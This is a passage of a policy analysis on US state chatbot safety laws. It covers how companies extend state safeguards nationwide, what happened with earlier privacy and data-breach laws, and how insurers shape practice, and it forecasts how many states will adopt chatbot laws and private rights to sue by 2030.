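Rules about a model's behaviour don't always require an early fork, because a developer can change what a chatbot says after the main training, through fine-tuning, filters or standing instructions. Tennessee's felony statute leaves less room for this. Businesses that build on someone else's model also inherit its developer's choices. Engine, which advocates for startups, complains that rules for the largest models affect startups in this way. A startup's users in a state with no law may also get a safeguard that the startup never chose.

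Audits are the clearest case of a state rule with national reach. From 2028, Illinois will require audits that examine how developers assess catastrophic risks, and developers don't assess those risks separately for each state. Other states have been more cautious. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes a new version of California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, under which a state agency will designate expert bodies to evaluate AI systems, though developers don't have to use them. Connecticut has a pilot programme for up to five such bodies, and Virginia is studying the idea. A developer that buys an evaluation could show it to customers and juries in any state.

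A company can extend a safeguard to other states, but not the statutory right to sue over that safeguard. If a company applies California's crisis protocol nationwide, people in every state may be equally safe. But if the protocol fails in Cleveland, the victim there has only an ordinary tort claim and may be less able to collect damages than someone in California.

### What happened with privacy rights

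Websites have had to choose whether to apply one jurisdiction's privacy rules everywhere since the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and the California Consumer Privacy Act in January 2020. Researchers can measure how a site responded by visiting it from different places.

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets people stop companies from selling their personal data, and usually requires companies to put an opt-out link on their home pages. In 2020, many online advertising businesses told a trade association that they were extending CCPA rights nationwide, according to MediaPost's *Many Online Companies Extend CCPA Rights Nationwide, Survey Finds*. Companies have a reason to give that answer even if it isn't true, so measurements of what they do are better evidence.

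Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time*, checked 1,016 websites twice a month from January to July 2023, visiting each from California, Virginia, Colorado, Utah and Illinois. Of the 581 sites that showed an opt-out link in at least one state, 453 (78%) showed it in all five, including Illinois, which had no comparable law. Nine showed it only in California.

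A site can show the link to people in other states without giving them the right to opt out. When Tran and colleagues clicked Walmart's link and chose Illinois as their state, the site told them that such requests were not available there. They didn't test how many other sites did the same, so 78% is an upper limit on the share of these sites that extended the right. Applying a state's rule nationwide also does little for people elsewhere if the company ignores the rule in that state, and compliance in California was patchy. About 30% of the sites that the act probably covered had no link there, and *PrivAudit* (2026) cites a test of 330 websites in which nearly 30% of opt-out requests failed.

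Some sites waited for each state to act. The number showing the link to Colorado visitors rose sharply around July 2023, when Colorado's own privacy law took effect.

Frankenreiter compared the privacy policies of 150 popular US websites with nine GDPR requirements. By October 2018, 52 of the sites met more than half of the requirements for European users, but only ten did so for Americans. Fifty-eight sites offered Europeans better terms than Americans. Google and Facebook gave users everywhere essentially the same policy, while Amazon rewrote its European policy and left the American one unchanged.

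Companies can also withdraw rights they have extended. In April 2018, Airbnb's US policy told users they could ask the company to erase their data. By January 2019, it offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

Websites earn advertising money by tracking visitors, and the amount of tracking also varies by place. For *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) visited 525 globally popular sites from ten countries. The sites made 50.5% fewer connections to trackers when the visit came from an EU country, but 28% of them showed a cookie banner in all ten countries. Yu and colleagues conclude that EU law mainly protects Europeans, an effect they call a "Brussels shield".

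The decision rule explains most of this. Links and banners cost little, so companies often show them to everyone, while limits on selling data or tracking people reduce revenue and tend to stay local. But among the 70 sites that had strengthened their policies, Frankenreiter found that larger sites were more likely to give Americans and Europeans the same rights. His model predicted a 24% chance of this for a typical shopping site with 22 million monthly visits and a 40% chance for one with 113 million. Dating and adult sites were also much more likely to do so. The result for larger sites doesn't fit the rule. If companies extended rights mainly to avoid the expense of a second version, small companies should do it more often, because they have less revenue to lose elsewhere and the second version costs them nearly as much.

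Frankenreiter suggests that customers' trust matters more to such sites, and that the largest companies may have wanted to persuade US regulators that new laws were unnecessary. If AI follows the same pattern, the largest and best-known developers, which are under the most scrutiny, would extend safeguards to everyone, while little-known companion apps would do the minimum in each state. The sample is small, though, and privacy differs from chatbot safety. Websites rarely face wrongful death suits for selling browsing histories, but AI companies can face them when a chatbot mishandles a crisis, so ordinary tort law should push AI companies towards uniform crisis protocols more strongly than it pushed websites towards uniform privacy rights.

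### What AI companies changed, and when

The large developers' safety frameworks predate California's SB 53, which has required them since January 2026. The references in *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) date version 2 of OpenAI's framework to April 2025 and version 3 of Google DeepMind's to 22 September 2025, a week before Newsom signed SB 53. Developers also faced pressure from the EU. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that they can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that also requires a framework.

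On 19 December 2025 Anthropic published a plan for complying with California's SB 53, the first from a major AI company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control over an AI system. Anthropic had supported the law, and *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports its argument that companies could no longer abandon their transparency commitments "quietly". A developer can still weaken its framework, but it has to publish the change and justify it. People in every state can read these documents, but only California can penalise a company for breaking SB 53.

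Illinois will add little to this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the state's framework duty begins in January 2028, two years after California's.

OpenAI wants more states to pass laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (July 2026), its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, described "reverse federalism", in which states pass laws that mirror one another and so "create a de facto national standard". He named three elements that states should copy: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned that other provisions risked "policy creep".

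This is close to what Vogel described. A company that must meet a standard in large states encourages other states to adopt it, partly to keep them from adopting a different one. Lehane's list also omits any rule on who pays for an injury. If every state followed his advice, developers would have one set of safety paperwork, but victims would still depend on each state's own tort law. He did say that states should keep experimenting with ways to protect young people.

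Protections for teenagers changed mainly after lawsuits, and OpenAI introduced its own before the statutes. The Raines sued the company on 26 August 2025. A week later it promised parental controls, and on 29 September it began offering them to ChatGPT users generally. Newsom signed California's chatbot law two weeks after that, and the law does not require parental controls. In January 2026 OpenAI began using software to estimate users' ages and apply stricter settings to those it judged to be minors. Adam's Law, which has much stricter rules on age, came eight months later.

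Character.AI went further than any state required. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 within a month. It was facing lawsuits from several families, including Megan Garcia's, and it cited news reports and questions from regulators. The day before, senators had introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. State law is a poor explanation for either company's changes, but the dates don't show how much was due to the lawsuits and how much to the publicity, because the lawsuits generated much of the publicity. The threat of legislation probably mattered too.

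Companies do restrict products state by state when a law threatens the whole product. According to Fortune, Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025 but still allowed licensed professionals to use AI for support tasks. The maker of Ash, an AI therapy app, then blocked access to it in Illinois. General-purpose chatbots, which many people also use for emotional support, stayed available there.

Companies have responded to an older Illinois law both by withholding a feature from the state and by dropping one everywhere. Since 2008 the law has let people sue companies that collect scans of their faces without consent, for at least $1,000 per violation. In 2018 Google left Illinois and Texas out of an app feature that matched users' selfies to paintings. Facebook paid $650 million to settle an Illinois class action over its face recognition, and in November 2021 said it would shut the system down worldwide.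 It cited public concern and unclear regulation, so the lawsuit was probably only one reason. Facebook's system was also harder to withhold from individual states than Google's feature, because it scanned photographs that people in different states shared with one another.

No published study appears to have checked whether chatbots treat users differently by state. Researchers could adapt Tran and colleagues' method by opening accounts from several states with the same stated age and recording the reminders, age checks and crisis messages each account receives. Doing this before and after 1 January 2027, when chatbot laws in five more states and a second New York law take effect, would show whether companies change their products only in those states.

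### Insurers as a second channel

Liability insurers can also make a company treat its users in every state alike. An insurer usually covers a company's liability across the country under one policy, so it has reason to care about risky practices wherever they occur. It can offer a lower premium, or any coverage at all, only if the company adopts a safeguard everywhere. In the earlier example, a safeguard costing 1% of revenue would lose the company $8.8 million outside the strict states, slightly more than the $8.5 million cost of limiting it to those states. A $500,000 premium discount for using the safeguard nationwide would change the decision.

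State laws affect what insurers charge even before anyone sues. Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk*, an article for insurance professionals, warns that new private rights of action expose every business that uses AI to more claims. Its examples include a Michigan bill that would let minors and their guardians seek punitive damages over harmful chatbots, and a Florida bill that would allow them up to $10,000 per violation. It also notes that the bills differ in their remedies, time limits and standards of evidence. These differences make a nationwide insurance policy harder to price and give insurers a reason to prefer simple conditions that apply everywhere.

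The article advises underwriters, who decide what an insurer will cover, to consider terms written specifically for AI. Those terms can exclude AI claims instead of setting safety conditions. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the US industry, has offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. An insurer that excludes AI claims has no reason to check a company's crisis protocol. Exclusions also leave victims worse off. If the company behind a small companion app has no coverage and few assets, a family may win in court and collect almost nothing, however generous the state's liability rule.

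Insurers will probably influence mid-sized companies most, such as tutoring services and retailers that add a chatbot to an existing product. These companies need insurance and are small enough for an insurer to set terms, while the largest developers can pay many claims themselves. There have also been too few verdicts and public settlements to show which safeguards reduce claims, so insurers can't yet require them with confidence.

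## Forecasting the next adoptions

A company is more likely to apply a safeguard everywhere as more states require it, so the number of legislatures that pass chatbot laws over the next few years matters to people in every state. Sixteen states had such a law by the end of October 2026. Two years of adoptions is too little data to project from, but three older kinds of state technology law show how fast such laws can spread and which parts end up similar from state to state.

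### Three earlier laws

Data-breach notification laws require organisations to tell people when they lose control of their personal data. California passed the first in 2002, and no other state followed for two years. In February 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that it had sold the records of about 145,000 people to criminals. It first notified only Californians, because no other state required notice. Twenty states passed breach laws that year.

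Comprehensive privacy laws give people rights over the data companies hold on them, such as the right to see it, delete it or stop its sale. California passed the first in 2018, and again no other state followed for two years. Virginia and Colorado passed theirs in 2021, and 14 states did so in 2023 and 2024. No state passed one in 2025. Oklahoma and Alabama did in early 2026, according to *Federal and State Privacy and AI Legislation in 2026* (Rice and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

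The table counts new adopters by the number of years since the first law. The percentages are adoption hazards. The breach dates come from Hamilton (2025), except Florida's. Hamilton dates Florida's law to 2014, but that statute replaced one from 2005, so the table uses 2005.

| Years since first law | Breach notification (from 2002) | Comprehensive privacy (from 2018) | Chatbots (from 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
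| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 (24%) |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | |
| 3 | 20 (41%) | 2 (4%) | |
| 4 | 13 (45%) | 2 (4%) | |
| 5 | 4 (25%) | 7 (16%) | |
| 6 | 6 (50%) | 7 (18%) | |
| 7 | 1 (17%) | 0 | |
| 8 | 1 (20%) | 2 (6%), by spring 2026 | |
| 9 to 16 | 4 | | |
| Total | 50 | 21 | 16 |

Autonomous-vehicle laws are harder to count by year because they cover so many subjects. Nevada passed the first in 2011, and about 29 states had at least one by 2018. But *The Future of AI Is in the States* (Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) found that only 18 had authorised testing on public roads by 2023, and only five had addressed the privacy of data the vehicles collect.

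### Subject, duty and remedy

| | Breach notification | Comprehensive privacy | Autonomous vehicles | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Same in all 50 states, with varying definitions of personal data | Same in 21 states | Varies: testing, truck convoys, insurance, taxes | Same in 16 states, with competing definitions of a chatbot |
| Duty | All require notice to the people affected; deadlines vary | Mostly alike | Sometimes opposite | Notice and crisis protocol nearly everywhere; rules for minors vary |
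| Remedy | State enforcement nearly everywhere; some states let individuals sue | State enforcement; only California lets consumers sue, and only over certain data breaches | Insurance minimums in some states, otherwise ordinary injury law | Four states clearly let injured users sue |

Data breach laws converged the most. *Comparative Analysis of Data Breach Laws* (Hayes, 2020) compared all the state statutes and found them much alike, with small differences that add up. Some states copied California's phrase about notifying people "in the most expedient time possible", according to *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024). Others set a fixed deadline. By 2018, 17 states had one, most commonly 45 days.

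A few differences between state laws prevent companies from sending everyone the same data breach letter. For example, California requires companies to tell people how a breach happened, while Massachusetts forbids it. The laws also keep changing, and Hamilton found that 35 states had amended theirs, including 22 that changed the definition of personal information.

Even so, Dempsey, in *IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource*, describes the state laws as effectively a nationwide rule. This is partly because they usually protect a state's residents wherever the company is based. Vaaler and Greenwood (2024) point out that a breach law in one large state can therefore reach any company with customers across the country.

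Autonomous-vehicle laws differ much more. New York requires the operator of a test vehicle to hold a driving licence, while Georgia exempts people whose car is driving itself. Florida lets people in self-driving cars use a phone at the wheel, and California restricts it. One likely reason is that legislators were writing rules for a product few people could use. Mallinson and colleagues cite an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety forecast of 3.5 million self-driving vehicles on American roads by 2025. Driverless taxi fleets had a few thousand vehicles in total that year.

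Chatbots already have a mass market, and their laws look more like breach laws, in that legislatures agreed on a basic duty but disagreed about who may sue. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all twelve laws require a notice and a crisis protocol, and that ten add duties for minors. Connecticut's law differs most from the rest because it forbids offering minors a companion bot that could foreseeably engage in certain harmful interactions.

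### From histories to yearly rates

The average hazard is the number of later adoptions divided by the number of state-years in which a state could have adopted. After California, 49 states passed breach laws over 242 such state-years, or 20% a year. The rate for privacy laws is 6%, from 20 adoptions over 339 state-years. For autonomous vehicles, it is about 11% for any law and 3% to 4% for a law that authorises testing.

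AI laws in general have spread at a similar rate. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists 27 laws affecting private AI companies, enacted by 14 states between 2023 and 2025. On average, about 10% of the states without such a law enacted their first each year.

Chatbot laws spread at 24% in 2026. A central estimate of 20% for the next four years seems reasonable, with 8% and 30% as slow and fast cases. The average for breach laws is a better guide than the average for privacy laws because chatbot injuries, like breaches, have identifiable victims, the basic duty costs little to meet, and both parties support it. By Hamilton's coding, half the states passed their breach laws under divided government. Privacy laws, by contrast, threatened a large industry's advertising revenue from the start.

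Adoption should be slower than in 2026, because the states most eager to act have already done so. Legislators introduced chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, and 24 of those states passed none of the laws counted here.

### How many states by 2027 and 2030

Thirty-four states have no chatbot law. At a 20% hazard, the expected total at the end of 2027 is:

$$16 + 34 \times 0.20 = 22.8$$

For 2030 the calendar matters. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd years, so they have two chances to act by then, in 2027 and 2029. The other 30 states have four. The expected total is:

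$$16 + 30\,(1-0.8^4) + 4\,(1-0.8^2) = 16 + 17.7 + 1.4 = 35.2$$

The table's estimate of how many states will let injured users sue is the number of new adopters times the share whose laws include that right, plus the four states that already have it.

| Case | Yearly hazard | Share of new laws with a right to sue | States with a law, end of 2027 | End of 2030 | States with a right to sue, end of 2027 | End of 2030 |
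|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 8% | 10% | 19 | 25 | 4 | 5 |
| Central | 20% | 20% | 23 | 35 | 5 | 8 |
| Fast | 30% | 35% | 26 | 41 | 8 | 13 |

These are averages for each case, and chance could move the actual count a few states up or down. An 80% range would be about 18 to 28 states with a law at the end of 2027, and 24 to 42 at the end of 2030.

The totals also depend on what counts as a chatbot law. Tobey and colleagues count twelve states. Adding Delaware, Illinois, Nevada and Vermont, which regulate only bots that offer mental health care, would raise the count used here from sixteen to twenty. At the same 20% hazard, starting from twelve gives about 20 states at the end of 2027, and starting from twenty gives 26. Changing the definition therefore changes the forecast about as much as halving the hazard does.

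The forecast's starting point could also change before the year ends. Michigan's SB 760 had passed one chamber and was still pending in November, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

### Sessions, failed bills, vetoes and incidents

Four states hold regular sessions only in odd years, so they had none in 2026. Of the 41 remaining states that were able to pass a first chatbot law that year, 11 (27%) did. The four may act faster than the rest in 2027. All four passed breach laws in 2005, their first regular session after the ChoicePoint disclosure, and Texas and Montana passed privacy laws in 2023. If each had a 35% chance of passing a first chatbot law in 2027 instead of 20%, the expected number of adoptions would rise by only 0.6, but Texas alone has about 9% of the US population.

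Most AI bills fail. The Future of Privacy Forum found that about 9% of the 210 bills it tracked in 2025 became law. Its 2026 chatbot tracker lists about 126 bills in 37 states, of which 13, or about 10%, became law that year. The share of states that pass a law can be much higher, because a legislature usually considers several bills. With 3.4 bills per state and about a 10% chance for each, a state has about a 31% chance of passing at least one. The actual share was 13 of 37 states, or 35%.

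The forecast needs no separate deduction for vetoes because the hazard rates count only bills that became law. Vetoes matter more in forecasting the right to sue. In 2024, Vermont's legislature passed a privacy bill that would have let consumers sue some companies, but Governor Phil Scott vetoed it.

An incident can push many states to act at once. Suppose there is a 15% chance that an incident doubles the hazard from 20% to 40% before the 2027 sessions end. The average hazard becomes $0.85 \times 0.20 + 0.15 \times 0.40 = 0.23$, which adds about one state to the 2027 total. If the incident happens, the expected total is about 30, above the range given earlier.

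On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI under their states' existing consumer protection laws, according to Zweifel-Keegan. The suits could lead to new AI liability rules by giving legislators a reason to act. But if the suits succeed, opponents of a new bill can argue that the old laws are enough.

Industry drafting probably leads to more laws but fewer that let people sue. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write rules that exempt some of their main products. Sponsors can more easily get a bill signed if large companies accept it, and companies rarely accept bills that allow private lawsuits.

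### The right to sue

The share of new laws that let injured users sue is the least certain number in the forecast. Four of the sixteen states clearly allow such suits, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from 7% to 52%. The share fell from two of five new adopters in 2025 to two of eleven in 2026, so the central case uses 20%.

The number of bills under consideration is a poor guide to future adoptions. In April 2026, *Citizens Group Says 25 States Are Eyeing AI Chatbot Laws* (Hanson, 2026) reported that 25 states were considering laws that would expose chatbot companies to civil claims and that three had passed one. Six months later, only four states clearly let users recover damages for personal injury.

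States can also later add a right to sue. If each of the twelve states without a clear one had a 2% chance of adding it each year, about one would do so by 2030, raising the central estimate to nine.

Data breach laws give legislators little evidence in favour of private lawsuits. Kesari compared identity theft reports in states that had adopted particular provisions with those in weighted combinations of states that had not. Requiring companies to notify a state regulator cut reports by about 10%, while a private right of action or the basic notice duty cut them by only about 3% to 5%. Courts often dismiss breach suits because the plaintiff cannot show a concrete loss. A family whose child has died can show one, so the comparison probably understates what a right to sue would do for people harmed by chatbots.

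The evidence also came late. Kesari's study of breach laws appeared more than five years after the last state had adopted one, and researchers still disagree about the effects of these laws. Vaaler and Greenwood found that the laws did not reduce the number of breaches.

Two other kinds of rule have much lower adoption rates. Three states passed frontier-model laws in 2025 and 2026, a hazard of about 3%. At that rate, about eight states would have one by the end of 2030, or five to sixteen if the hazard is between 1% and 8%. No state has made AI developers strictly liable for injuries in general. Zero adoptions in 96 state sessions is consistent with any hazard up to about 3%, so zero to six states could adopt such a rule by 2030.

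### Why early curves mislead

Forecasters often fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve to a law's early adopters. The curve has three unknowns: the speed, the midpoint, and the ceiling, meaning the number of states that will ever adopt. Chatbot laws have two data points, 5 states in 2025 and 16 in 2026, and a logistic curve with any ceiling above 16 can pass exactly through both. At the end of 2027, the curve reaches 20 states if the ceiling is 20, 23 if it is 25, and 33 if it is 50. By 2030 the three curves reach 20, 25 and 50.

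Such projections would have been wrong for the older breach laws. At the end of 2004, one state had a breach law and no other had adopted one in two years. The method would have predicted almost no adoptions in 2005, but twenty states adopted laws that year. At the end of 2006, after two years in which an average of 42% of the remaining states adopted a law each year, it would have predicted that one state would still lack a law at the end of 2011. Four states still lacked one then, and the last two did not adopt laws until 2018.

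The forecast for privacy laws erred in the other direction and was too high. From 2023 to 2024 the hazard was 17%, which implied five new laws in 2025 and four or five more in 2026. The actual numbers were zero and, by spring 2026, two. If each of the 31 remaining states had had an independent 17% chance of passing a law in 2025, the probability that none would do so was about 0.3%. The hazard much more likely fell in all of them at once, because legislators had turned to other subjects or the willing states had already passed laws. Rice and Zweifel-Keegan describe an "amendment era", in which states with privacy laws keep revising them. Chatbot legislation may follow the same pattern, since California and New York each passed a second law within about a year of the first.

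A constant hazard has its own bias because it is the same for every remaining state, however willing that state is to adopt. If half the remaining states instead have a hazard of 32% and half have 8%, the average in 2027 is still 20%, but the expected total in 2030 falls from 35 to 33. This happens because the willing states tend to adopt early, so those remaining are mostly reluctant. The gap would keep growing after 2030.

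### With and without a federal statute

These forecasts assume that Congress will not replace state AI liability laws, an assumption supported by its record on other subjects. Congress has passed no general statute replacing state data-breach laws in the 24 years since California's, state privacy laws in eight years, or state autonomous-vehicle laws in 15 years. The House passed a bill on self-driving cars in 2017, but the Senate did not. Together, the three subjects give 47 years without such a statute. A simple estimate from that record is a chance of about 2% a year that Congress will pass one for AI liability, or 8% by the end of 2030.

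AI has stronger federal momentum than any of those subjects did, so a 30% chance of a federal statute on chatbot safety by the end of 2030 seems more realistic than 8%. Such a statute would be more likely to set a floor for state laws than a ceiling, mainly because Democrats will control the House. The specialists Rice and Zweifel-Keegan also advised in spring 2026, "Don't count on a federal uniform standard", though they gave no probability.

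The table gives the most likely result for chatbot safeguards in 2030 under each case. The percentages are judgements, and the state totals assume that any federal statute passes at the end of 2028. If the statute sets a floor, the hazard then drops to 12%, because a federal minimum makes a state law less urgent. If it sets a ceiling, no more states act.

| Federal law by end of 2030 | Chance | Expected states with a chatbot law | Likeliest result | Its probability |
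|---|---|---|---|---|
| No statute on chatbots | 70% | 35 | De facto uniformity | 50% |
| Floor | 20% | 32 | De facto uniformity | 55% |
| Ceiling | 10% | 28 | Convergence | 45% |

Without a federal statute, the main alternative to de facto uniformity is fragmentation, which has a 40% probability. The sixteen states already have about a third of the US population. If 35 states had laws, their share would be around 70%. The company in the earlier example, with $1 billion in US revenue, would spend $8.5 million a year to keep a separate version for strict states. Today it would extend a safeguard to every state if the safeguard cost up to about 1.3% of revenue. At a 70% share, that limit would rise to 2.8%. Notices and crisis protocols are well below that limit, but age checks may not be.

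New York's second law is the main reason to keep the chance of fragmentation high. Penalties for giving minors a feature on its banned list could include shutting down the chatbot, according to Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). If other states write their own lists, and the lists conflict or make companies lose many teenage users, a single version of a chatbot may no longer work for the whole country. This forecast gives convergence only a 10% chance, because no earlier law suggests that states will agree on who may sue.

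A federal floor would require a minimum set of safeguards everywhere, and companies would probably also adopt the cheaper state requirements nationwide. Convergence rises to 25% because some states would copy the federal text, and fragmentation falls to 20%.

A federal ceiling would bring the rules closest together, because it would displace state duties and the rights to sue that depend on them. Adults in every state would then have the same federal protections and an ordinary injury claim. Convergence would still have only a 45% chance, because a ceiling would probably exempt laws that protect minors, as the July text of the FRONTIER Act does, and most state chatbot laws would then survive in part. Fragmentation would have a 35% chance and de facto uniformity 20%.

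Weighting each case by its probability gives chances of about 48% for de facto uniformity, 36% for fragmentation and 16% for convergence. The expected number of states with a law in 2030 is 34.

### How earlier predictions fared

No other state had copied Colorado's broad 2024 AI act by early December 2026, although many people expected some to when it passed. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, but the governor vetoed it. Legislators did propose bills on high-risk AI, which made up 11% of the bills that Future of Privacy Forum tracked in 2025. The prediction was a little more accurate about the act's vocabulary, since Future of Privacy Forum describes Colorado's definitions as "quietly influential".

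Colorado replaced its own act in May 2026, which is much stronger evidence against that prediction than two years without a copy, because other legislatures no longer have the original statute to copy. The two-year gap would not have disproved the prediction on its own. California's breach law and its privacy law both went two years without a follower, and the breach law then spread to twenty states in one year.

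Predictions can be scored properly only if they include probabilities, which few commentators gave. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0. A forecast of 70% that at least one state would copy Colorado by the end of 2026 would score 0.49 if none did, and a forecast of 20% would score 0.04.

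Other predictions held up better. In 2023 Mallinson and colleagues argued that the states would largely shape American AI policy, and three years later Congress had passed no general AI statute. In October 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum named algorithmic pricing as an emerging subject for 2026. By the following spring Maryland had passed a law against using customers' personal data to set their prices, and Connecticut's SB 5, which contains a similar ban, was awaiting the governor's signature.
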